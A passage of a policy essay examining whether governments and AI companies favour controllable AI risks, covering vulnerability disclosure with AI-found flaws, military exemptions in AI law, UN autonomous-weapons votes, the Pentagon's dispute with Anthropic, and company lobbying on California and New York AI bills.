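When flaws are easier to find, they are also easier to replace, so an agency gives up less by reporting one. If the flaw's yearly value falls from 10 to 3, the break-even chance falls from 20% to 6%. Spies can also still use a flaw after it is reported, because many targets are slow to install fixes. A week after the PHP flaws became public, China had patched only 4% of its exposed services, while the US had patched just over a quarter, according to Che. But slow patching also left most of the exposed American services open to attack by criminals.

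As AI makes flaws easier to find, an agency could respond by keeping more of them secret, each for less time. At a 40% yearly chance of discovery, the chance in a single month is only about 4%, and the expected loss is about 2. If the first month of spying were worth 5, the agency would gain by using the flaw for a month and then reporting it. Early access under the order makes this more attractive because it restores some of the exclusivity the agency loses when AI makes flaws easier to find. For up to 30 days, the agency could use a model that most other people don't have, and might find flaws that weaker public models miss.

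### How the three views fare

Software flaws are the clearest case of states keeping a controlled threat, since officials who keep a flaw secret intend it to stay open. But officials also report flaws that their spies could have used. Healey and Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*, write that some flaws were so dangerous that the NSA's own hackers wanted to tell software makers about them.

The coordination view explains less. The US reports flaws without asking China or Russia to do the same, because fixing them protects American networks whatever its rivals do. It would also want to keep some flaws secret for spying even if its rivals gave up hacking. A treaty against hoarding flaws might offer enough protection to make up for the lost intelligence, but inspectors would find it almost impossible to check whether a spy agency knew about a flaw.

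The charter seems to accept that some risks are worth taking. It describes keeping a flaw secret as "a considered risk" that is often the only way to discover serious intrusions, and in principle each decision depends on the evidence about that flaw. But the public can't check whether officials weigh that evidence fairly, and the people who gain from keeping a flaw secret also know the most about it.

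### Possible reforms

Congress could pass a law requiring agencies to report flaws. The equities process is only policy, apart from the duty to report to Congress, so a president can change it, although the intelligence committees must be told. Healey told Zero Day that he could imagine the Trump administration reversing the default and keeping flaws unless there was a reason to report them. Senators introduced the PATCH Act days after WannaCry to write the process into law, but Congress didn't pass it.

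Such a law could give agencies 90 days to report each flaw unless a senior official signed an extension. This would suit flaws found with AI better than the present yearly review, since a flaw that eleven people can find in six weeks shouldn't wait a year to be reviewed again. The law would also have to cover bought flaws, and some sellers would then refuse to deal with the US. The agencies would lose some intelligence as a result, but the law would also reduce American demand for flaws that sellers offer to several customers.

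The number of flaws is a harder problem. The board reported 39 in a year, while Glasswing's members found more than 129,000 in four months. Most of these would be of little use to a spy. Times Leader cites a Google report that found hackers had exploited only about 0.2% of the flaws found in the first half of 2026. But 0.2% of 129,000 is about 260, too many for a monthly committee to debate one by one. If government models find flaws at anything like this rate, the law will need to require that most go straight to repair, so that the board can spend its time on disputed cases.

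Publishing more figures would be easier, and agencies already have to compile some of them. The govinfo text of the law requires a classified yearly report to Congress on how many flaws agencies submitted for review and how many they reported to software makers. The version on Lexaris also requires the number excluded from review and a public appendix. The Director of National Intelligence can skip a year's report after notifying the committees. The appendix must include how many reported flaws the makers fixed, a figure the agencies don't collect.

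Publishing only the percentage of flaws reported would mislead the public. Suppose an agency submits 40 flaws and keeps 4, so it reports 90%. The next year it uses AI to find 4,000, most of them minor, and keeps 100. Its reporting rate rises to 97.5%, although it is keeping 25 times as many flaws. The public would need to know how many flaws the agency kept and roughly how serious they were. Publishing yearly totals would tell foreign spies little, since they already know that the NSA keeps some flaws.

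A more ambitious reform would separate the agencies that defend networks from those that attack them. In December 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama recommended moving the NSA's defensive directorate into a separate agency. The group also said the government should get zero-days fixed quickly, and use them only briefly and in rare cases. In 2016 the NSA instead merged its defensive and spying directorates. The Cybersecurity Directorate it created in 2019 is also part of the NSA.

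Software makers might trust a separate defensive agency more, and its leaders would have no hacking operations to protect. The NSA can reply that attackers understand flaws best and that its defenders learn from working beside them. Separation would achieve little if the spies could keep their discoveries from the defenders. Gold Eagle partly separates the two jobs by putting repair under the Treasury. But the NSA still judges which models are most capable at hacking, and the order gives it a leading role in designing early access.

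### Figures that would settle the question

| Yearly figure | What is public |
|---|---|
| Flaws reported to software makers or the public | 39 for the 2023 fiscal year |
| Flaws submitted for review | Nothing; the law requires a classified count |
| Flaws excluded from review | Nothing; the law requires a classified count |
| Reported flaws that the makers fixed | Nothing; the agencies don't collect this |
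| Flaws that agencies found with AI, and the number they kept | No known count |
| Kept flaws that someone else later found | No known count |

The last two figures matter most. If agencies reported almost all the serious flaws that their AI models found, and did so within weeks, it would be hard to argue that they preferred insecure software. That argument would be much stronger if they kept more serious flaws each year while outsiders found a growing share of the same ones, because officials honestly weighing the risks would respond to those discoveries by keeping fewer.

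## Do governments exempt their own weapons and security uses from AI rules?

European legislators excluded military and intelligence uses of AI from the EU's main AI law. American agencies that keep a software flaw secret must at least follow a written procedure.

### What the legal texts leave out

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans some uses of AI and sets requirements such as testing and human oversight for others. Article 2(3), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies regardless of who runs the system, so it also covers a contractor working for an intelligence service.

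For example, the Act forbids police from scanning a crowd with live face recognition to find a shoplifter. If an intelligence service scans the same crowd for national security, the Act doesn't apply. If the service later lends the system to the police, the Act applies to what the police do with it.

The legislators gave their reasons in an explanatory paragraph, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*. The EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states. Defence is also subject to public international law, which the legislators called "the more appropriate legal framework" for military AI.

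These reasons don't fully explain how wide the exclusion became. The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, excluded only military systems. Slovenia, which was chairing the talks among member states, proposed excluding national security as well. Journalists later reported that France had pressed hardest for this. The European Parliament's version did not include the national security exclusion, and civil-society groups opposed it. One of them, ECNL (2022), pointed out that the EU treaties refer to "military *or* defence" implications, so the two words may cover different things. The exclusion in the final text lists military, defence and national security purposes.

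The member states won the exception they wanted in the last round of negotiations. *The AI Act National Security Exception* argues that it contravenes earlier EU case law. In 2020 the EU's highest court ruled that governments that make phone companies hand over data cannot escape EU law just by invoking national security. A future ruling could therefore narrow the exception. National security is exempt and public security is not, but the two are hard to separate, since a terrorist attack threatens both. Critics of police technology worry that a government could relabel a police operation as national security to avoid the rules. Statewatch's *Cop out* warns that AI can give discriminatory policing "a veneer of technical objectivity".

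The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, opened an AI convention for signature in 2024. Under Article 3, countries need not apply the convention to activities that protect their "national security interests", but those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The article excludes defence completely, because the organisation's 1949 statute keeps defence out of its work. Civil-society groups unsuccessfully asked the negotiators to drop the national-security exception.

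The member states acted to exempt their security agencies from the AI Act, and the agencies benefit. The texts don't show what the agencies want to do with that freedom. A government might only want to keep the EU's Court of Justice from reviewing its intelligence work. But if international law is the better place for military rules, governments should be willing to write some there. They have had the chance in the talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input.

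### Four votes at the United Nations

Every UN member has a seat on the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. Since 2023 it has voted each autumn on a resolution about autonomous weapons:

| Year | For | Against | Abstained | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
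| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The United States voted for the resolutions under President Biden and against them under President Trump. The resolutions also became more demanding, from mainly asking the UN Secretary-General to collect countries' views in 2023 to calling for negotiations in 2026. The change in the American vote could therefore reflect the new government's preferences, or an older reluctance that only showed once voting yes meant supporting negotiations.

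India, by contrast, was no longer among the opponents by 2024, after objecting in 2023 that a UN process would compete with talks already under way in Geneva. Hindustan Times' *Rules about LAWS* notes that India chaired the first official expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) in 2017, and urges the country to lead the search for a global framework.

China abstained in 2026. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told AFP that China supports a binding treaty only once conditions have "matured", according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. She calls this a "carefully cultivated ambiguity" in The Times of Israel's *UN to debate rules for ‘killer robots’*. In 2018 China had suggested a definition of autonomous weapons that covered only those that, among other things, nobody could stop once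 launched and that killed indiscriminately. Few armies want such a weapon, so China would give up almost nothing by banning it.

A government can vote for one of these resolutions without giving up much. The resolutions aren't binding, and a country without an AI weapons programme gives up nothing by supporting a ban. Panama, which helped lead the push for a treaty, has no army. A country that does want the weapons can also vote yes and rely on Washington and Moscow to block the treaty. We can infer more from a vote against, because a government loses some goodwill by casting it. But that vote shows only that the government dislikes that text in that forum, not whether it would accept a ban with reliable inspections.

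### The November 2026 conference

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member countries decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. They hold a review conference every five years, most recently on 16–20 November 2026.

Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons. About 100 countries wanted such rules fairly soon, but the US, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The US had offered a five-year process to write non-binding guidelines. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty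 and accused some states of "weaponizing" the consensus rule.

Russia nearly kept the conference from starting by blocking the agenda. It demanded that observers speak only at the end of the session, and no other country supported it, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Excélsior had reported before the conference that Russia was fighting over procedure to stop the EU from denouncing the war in Ukraine at the meeting, so this obstruction may have had little to do with AI.

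Early on the Saturday, the countries agreed to spend two years working out an instrument. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), government experts will recommend what legal force it should have, and a binding treaty is still possible. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement". Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) quotes campaigners complaining of a "watered-down mandate". Opponents of a treaty accepted a faster timetable than the Americans had offered but made no commitments.

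### Why refuse to negotiate?

Fear of rivals is a natural explanation for these exemptions, because limits on autonomous weapons are hard to verify. Autonomy is mostly software, so two drones with the same hardware can differ only in whether a person has to approve the shot, and an owner could change a drone's software after an inspection. Outsiders also disagree about whether such weapons have already been used. The Times of Israel carried a report that Russia had used fully autonomous drones in Ukraine, while experts cited by IBTimes UK said there was no evidence yet that anyone had used fully autonomous lethal weapons.

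At a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described governments as caught in a prisoner's dilemma. Only 35 of the 85 countries there endorsed a declaration of principles for responsible use. They included Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the US or China. The declaration wasn't binding, so a country that signed it could still have responded to a rival that ignored it. Fear of cheating is therefore a poor reason to refuse to sign, although a government may worry that a voluntary commitment will later become law.

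The same difficulty arises in Geneva. A government that feared only cheating could join treaty negotiations, insist on strong inspections and block the result if it didn't get them. The US, Russia and Israel opposed starting negotiations at all. Their opposition is evidence against the coordination view, but it isn't decisive, because other countries can take a draft elsewhere. In 1996 governments agreed to weak rules on landmines under the Geneva convention, and within about a year and a half those that were dissatisfied had written and signed a complete ban outside it. A great power that expects this to happen again has reason to stop the drafting early.

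The view that some actors prefer AI threats they can control explains the refusal to ban autonomous weapons more simply than a coordination problem does. Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, but a drone that chooses its own target keeps working. An army would have that advantage even if its enemy had no autonomous weapons, so a ban could leave it worse off even if everyone obeyed.

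Governments argue that autonomous weapons could save lives. A paper the US submitted to the Geneva talks in 2018 described humanitarian benefits such as more accurate targeting. The International Committee of the Red Cross replies that the weapons can be "unpredictable" and may misidentify targets. It wants to ban weapons whose effects their users can't adequately foresee or control, and weapons that target people directly. A government that believes these weapons are accurate should have little trouble accepting the first ban. It might object that a new treaty is unnecessary because the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate weapons, but it would still have to explain why repeating the rule would do harm.

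### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute inside the United States is better evidence, because both sides accepted real losses. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude in March 2025, signed a $200 million contract that July, and in September demanded that Claude be available for all lawful uses. Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

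Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei argued that today's best AI systems aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*, he accepted that the military, not companies, should make operational decisions, but said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede to" unrestricted use. The Pentagon denied wanting either of the two uses the company refused to allow.

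On 4 March 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that officials normally reserve for firms tied to foreign adversaries. This bars defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Hegseth used two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court:

- In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation as a violation of free speech. She found that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic", in words quoted by Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.
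- On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would change Claude to block tasks the Pentagon considered necessary. It had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions but held that the law turned on its actions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, didn't think the law covered a contractor's "honest and upfront" restrictions.

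On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The second designation therefore remains in force for now.

The Pentagon has found it hard to stop using Claude. It used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran even after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), and the NSA was using Mythos during the dispute. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a hurried move to other suppliers. On 20 November the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said it no longer used Claude for "war activities". He also complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development in general, which is much broader than the two exclusions the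 company describes in court.

Anthropic claims the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. No court has confirmed the figure, and the company may have won some customers by standing firm.

### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks failed. OpenAI lists three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no "high-stakes automated decisions". According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI restated these limits in July and added that companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone".

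On paper these limits go further than Anthropic's, but the contract wording that OpenAI published in February suggests why the Pentagon accepted them. It allowed all lawful uses, and barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. The Pentagon writes its own policy, which makes this limit much easier for it to accept than one that a supplier can enforce. According to Hindustan Times, the administration said in March that American policy did not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons. OpenAI later strengthened the wording on surveillance.

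The Pentagon's refusal of Anthropic's terms on weapons doesn't show that it would reject a ban that bound every country. Those terms would have bound the US but not China, and a player in a prisoner's dilemma also refuses to be restrained alone. The Pentagon's refusal of the surveillance limit is harder to explain as a coordination problem, since mass surveillance of Americans doesn't help the US match Chinese weapons. The Pentagon may have wanted to keep the option of such surveillance. It may also have objected to any supplier having a veto, even over things it never planned to do, and its acceptance of OpenAI's terms fits that explanation well.

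Neither motive required the supply-chain label. If the Pentagon only wanted a model without Anthropic's restrictions, it could have bought one elsewhere without restricting its contractors' use of Claude. The appeals court accepted that contractors' use of Claude could also be a danger, while Judge Lin saw the label as punishment. On either account, the Pentagon acted to keep its freedom to use AI as it saw fit. Showing that it intended to build weapons that choose their own targets would require evidence of its plans.

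Congress could distinguish the two motives by writing Anthropic's two limits into law. If the Pentagon objects only to private vetoes, it would have no reason to oppose the bill.

### Giving up weapons a country already has

Governments have sometimes accepted bans that required them to give up weapons they had. Britain, France, Germany and Italy joined the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 and destroyed large stocks of landmines. Many other members had no landmines or had only suffered from them. In all, members have destroyed more than 55 million mines. The US, Russia, China and India never joined.

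Finland joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines in 2012 and destroyed about a million of them. In 2025, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania all decided to leave the treaty, citing the danger from Russia. This is good evidence for the coordination view, because these countries had lived without the weapon for years and wanted it back when a neighbour outside the treaty became more threatening.

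President Nixon unilaterally renounced US biological weapons in 1969, three years before the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature. His advisers thought germs were too slow and unpredictable to be much use in battle, and the US already had nuclear weapons. They also saw that poorer countries could copy a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The Soviet Union signed the convention, which has no inspections, then cheated on an enormous scale by secretly expanding its programme. When Russia's president Boris Yeltsin admitted this in 1992, the US did not restart its own programme, because its restraint had never depended on Soviet restraint.

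Campaigners quoted by Excélsior warn that autonomous drones are relatively cheap to make and could multiply quickly. In this respect, the drones resemble biological weapons. If they let small states and armed groups threaten expensive ships and air bases, the great powers could lose more from the spread of drones than they gain from owning them, and a ban would then serve their interests. But Nixon's generals had little use for biological weapons, whereas armies in Ukraine already depend on drones, and Ukraine's defence industry is pushing to develop autonomous swarms.

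## Do AI companies support rules that would cut into their own business?

Governments can exempt their own armies from AI rules, but a company that wants an exemption has to persuade a legislature. Some critics say AI companies exaggerate AI's dangers to win rules that shut out smaller rivals, while others say the companies fight any rule that would bind them. A company trying to shut out rivals would support rules that are expensive to follow, while one trying to avoid regulation would oppose those rules, or support them only once compliance had become cheap.

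### Fear as a way to win rules

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups. Sacks was answering a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas.

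Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after he had left the job. Kahn (2026) describes the exchange in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. (The DMV is the driver-licensing office in many American states, known for long queues.) Sacks predicted that models would have to wait in line for testing and approval while China carried on without such limits. On a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker passed on a story that Amodei had said Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. The story is hearsay, so it adds little to the charge, and an Anthropic executive called it "complete and utter nonsense". A July opinion piece, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), had already argued that Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition".

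In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), Amodei says Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. His main example is SB 53, a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety procedures. Its main requirements apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic supported this exemption for smaller companies and proposed an early version of it. Amodei adds that harming startups would make no sense for Anthropic because it works with tens of thousands of them.

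The exemption is good evidence against Sacks's charge, because a law can't raise costs much for companies it exempts. The point about customers is weaker, because Anthropic could want startups that build products on Claude to succeed and still want those that train competing models to fail.

SB 53 could still help Anthropic against companies just above the law's revenue threshold. If complying cost $5 million a year, that would be 0.8% of revenue for a company earning $600 million, but less than 0.01% for Anthropic, whose revenue Kahn puts at a yearly rate of $65 billion. Anthropic had also been publishing a safety policy since 2023, so the law mostly required what it was already doing, while less careful competitors would have to catch up.

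Export controls on chips fit Sacks's accusation better than SB 53 does. Amodei wants to stop China from buying advanced American chips, which would hold back Chinese developers without reducing Anthropic's own supply. But Anthropic stopped selling its services to companies under Chinese control, and Amodei says this cost it significant revenue. A company that wanted only the commercial advantage could have lobbied for the controls while still selling to those companies.

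Anthropic's accusers have interests too, since investors in startups may profit from lighter rules. We can judge people's sincerity partly by what they said before they had money at stake. Amodei co-wrote a well-known paper on AI accidents in 2016, five years before he helped found Anthropic. This suggests he believes his warnings, but it doesn't show that every rule he favours is good for the public.

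### Were the Mythos warnings marketing?

In April 2026, the security researcher Bruce Schneier said in The Tech Report's *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”* that many smaller models were just as capable as Mythos. He accused Anthropic of persuading people of a leap in ability that might not have happened.

Marketing can work without any new law, because buyers may pay more for a model they believe is frighteningly good at finding flaws. Anthropic lost sales at first by keeping the model from most customers, but the restriction made the model famous.

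The number of flaws that Project Glasswing members later found shows that the danger was real, but not that Mythos was unique. The security company Aisle's work with cheaper models suggests that it may not have been. If Schneier is right about the smaller models, Anthropic overstated its lead and understated how many people already had a dangerous tool. That would be a reason to rely less on restricting one model and more on repairing software quickly.

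If the warnings were a sales campaign, they were also a risky one. Baker complained that Amodei's gloom was turning the public against AI and increasing opposition to data centres, which Anthropic needs as much as its rivals do. Amodei replied that the public distrusts AI companies for other reasons. He thought the most accurate criticism of the companies was that they "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world".

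### What the capture studies found

Research on AI lobbying gives more support to the accusation that companies fight rules. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts from Congress, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, none of whom then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI in the United States.

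| Channel of influence | What companies do | Interviews that raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby officials at meetings, dinners and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund researchers and supply their computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold awkward facts and publicise helpful ones | 9 |
| Status | Use the prestige of executives and engineers | 7 |
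| Media capture | Shape news coverage | 7 |

Companies can set the agenda simply by telling officials that regulation would give China the lead. They can also move the argument into technical details, where they know far more than anyone else. One expert compared debating companies on those details to arguing with an army about its own statistics.

Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules against competitors, and two of them doubted it was happening. One said AI companies had little to protect because they hadn't yet found commercial success, but they since have. The other said regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. This is still a good point, because a company that can raise a billion dollars can also afford a safety report.

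Wei and colleagues chose their experts partly by convenience. Their counts show how many interviews a channel came up in, not how much influence it had. Showing the experts a list may also have prompted them to mention items on it. But other figures are consistent with the findings. The number of lobbyists working on AI in the US rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and industry hired 85% of those working on it in 2023. In Europe, 77% of the AI meetings that senior European Commission members registered in 2023 were with industry.

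These figures measure access. Wei and colleagues count lobbying as capture only if it produces a policy that goes against the public interest, and most of their experts did not think American AI policy had been captured. Legislators also need to hear from companies, which often understand the technology best.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues use the term "regulatory capture" more freely in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026). They listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture, from lobbying and bribery to hype, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. In 49 of the articles, they also found arguments used to justify such conduct, most often that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) or amounts to red tape (15).

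Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection that the researchers had put together because the articles concerned capture. The other 75 were Reuters stories from three periods between late 2023 and early 2025, around major AI summits and the EU's negotiations on its AI Act. The difference between the two groups is large:

| | 25 hand-picked articles | 75 Reuters articles |
|---|---|---|
| Instances per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
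| Articles showing lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles showing officials and companies swapping staff | 24% | 5% |
| Articles with no capture | 0 | 11 |

Two people coded each article separately. Their choices of mechanisms matched exactly for 21 articles, partly overlapped for 44 and didn't overlap at all for 35. They settled their differences by discussion, so the total of 249 depends heavily on those discussions. The total also includes cases of companies ignoring copyright or privacy law, which may be illegal but don't necessarily corrupt a regulator.

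The sample can't show how common capture is or whether it changed any law, as Birhane and colleagues acknowledge. Reporters may never learn of a successful private meeting. The Reuters articles averaged about two mechanisms each in the first two periods and three in the last, but the increase could reflect a change in what Reuters chose to cover.

The arguments the coders recorded are more useful for comparing the two accusations. The coders described them in their own words and then grouped them into 11 types, all of which favour fewer, later or softer rules, or more use of AI. If companies were often demanding strict rules out of fear, the coders should have found that argument too, although they were looking for deregulation and may have been less likely to record it.

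### Positions on particular laws

AI companies took sides on each of these five measures:

| Law or bill | What it required | Exemption by size | Company positions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Technical documents; risk assessment and incident reports for the most powerful models | Strictest duties start above a computing threshold | OpenAI lobbied against a "high risk" label for general-purpose models; Mistral sought an exemption | Passed in 2024 |
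| California SB 1047 | Safety plans, the means to shut a model down, outside audits, and lawsuits by the state over serious harm | Models costing less than $100 million to train | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic sought changes, then gave cautious support; Elon Musk of xAI supported it | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| Ten-year federal freeze on state AI laws | Would have blocked state rules without replacing them | None | Anthropic opposed it; lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft reportedly backed it | Senate removed it, 99–1, in July 2025 |
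| California SB 53 | Published safety procedures, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Main duties start above $500 million in revenue | Anthropic supported it; OpenAI asked the state to accept compliance with federal or EU rules instead | Signed in September 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety procedures; incident reports within 72 hours | Main duties start above $500 million in revenue | The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it; OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final version | Signed in December 2025, in force from January 2027 |

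The clearest comparison is between two California bills that the same state senator introduced a year apart, aimed at the same companies. SB 1047 would have let the state sue a developer whose model caused a disaster, with penalties linked to the cost of training the model. SB 53 mainly requires disclosure and caps fines at $1 million per violation, which is about eight minutes of revenue for Anthropic at its yearly rate of $65 billion.

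Anthropic's record on SB 1047 is mixed. It asked legislators to drop a proposed new agency and to limit the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After they amended the bill, Amodei wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic had helped weaken the bill, but the amended version was still stronger than anything California has passed since. Musk's support for the bill also went against xAI's immediate interest, but xAI was behind OpenAI at the time, and he may have thought that slowing everyone down would help his company.

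New York's law became milder in much the same way. The legislature's version barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million, which left the law close to SB 53.

The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed described companies in Europe trying to widen the exemption for open-source models and raise the computing threshold for the strictest rules. Two of them mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who had a stake in the French developer Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have spared the company. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that European companies wanted the Act as a barrier, because companies with that aim would have fought to keep the requirements strict and the exemptions narrow.

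The proposed freeze on state laws is awkward for companies that say they oppose only a patchwork of different rules, because it included no national law to replace the patchwork. Amodei made this objection in a June 2025 essay. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that he asked Congress for a transparency standard instead. In December 2025 President Trump ordered officials to challenge state AI laws in court, which again put pressure on the states without setting a national standard.

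### Limiting liability in Illinois

In April 2026, press reports said that OpenAI was backing an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would limit developers' liability for "critical harms". These included the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer would not be liable if it had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI defended the bill as a way to reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use AI, but Anthropic opposed it.

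Suppose a $5 million precaution would cut the yearly chance of a $2 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. It would prevent $10 million of expected damage, so a company that had to pay for the damage would take the precaution. Under the Illinois bill, a company could skip the precaution, save $5 million and leave the $10 million of expected damage to the victims, as long as a court didn't consider the omission reckless. Publishing a report wouldn't change that calculation.

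There is a fair case for some protection from liability, because a developer can't foresee everything that criminals will do with a general-purpose tool. Most people wouldn't make a carmaker pay when a bank robber escapes in its car. Ball's proposal would also protect developers, but only those that a private body has checked. The Illinois bill required much less of developers in return, and its protection applied to the largest disasters.

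The bill is the best example supporting the second accusation. OpenAI was supporting a bill that would have shifted part of its own risk to other people, not asking for a rule that smaller companies would struggle to meet. Fear of falling behind a rival doesn't explain that support very well, because every large developer would have received the same protection.

### Money for elections

Companies and investors have also spent heavily to influence who writes AI laws. Andreessen Horowitz announced in 2023 that it would support candidates who shared its views and oppose those who would "kill America's advanced technological future". One expert in Wei and colleagues' study said that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI, so the announcement may have influenced them before anyone spent any money.

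Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who gave as an individual. It soon targeted Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own committees. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

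Anthropic's donation was a small sacrifice, since by Kahn's figures the company was taking in that much in about a day at the end of 2025. The donation shows that Anthropic wants regulation but not why, because a donor that wanted to burden competitors could have made the same gift.

The RAISE Act exempted most startups from its main duties, so a donor who cared only about startups had little reason to fund a campaign against Bores, its sponsor. Andreessen Horowitz may have feared that a modest law would lead to stricter ones, or that 50 states would each write their own. It may also have wanted to protect its investments in large AI companies, which the law did cover. Under any of these explanations, the firm was trying to keep rules away from the industry and did not want them as a barrier against newcomers.

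### What companies accept and what they resist

AI companies have mostly accepted disclosure. They have also become more willing to accept outside audits, and in September 2026 several signed a voluntary White House accord that includes such audits. But they resist rules that could make them pay for a disaster or stop a release.

OpenAI's change of position on licensing is harder to interpret. In 2023, when OpenAI was well ahead of its competitors, Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, which might have protected that lead. Two years later, he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. By then OpenAI had close rivals at home and in China, and it could have lost customers while waiting for approval. Commercial interest could explain the change, but so could a new view of the danger or greater worry about China.

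The theory that incumbents want barriers explains little of the record. It predicts support for expensive rules that cover small companies, but the largest developers opposed SB 1047 even though it spared those companies. The R Street Institute argues that fierce competition gives established companies a reason to seek protection, and reports that quality-adjusted prices for generative AI have fallen by about 80% since 2023. Evidence that they acted on this motive would be a bill that the leading companies supported and that hurt newcomers more than themselves. None of the laws in the table fits that description well.

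Competition explains some of the resistance, since a company may refuse to delay its models if foreign rivals don't have to delay theirs. But California's laws apply to any developer that does business there, and nearly all the leading American developers do. A company that felt forced to race against them should have welcomed SB 1047 as a partial remedy. OpenAI said that such rules belonged at the federal level. That position is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if the industry had pushed as hard for a federal law as it did against the state ones.

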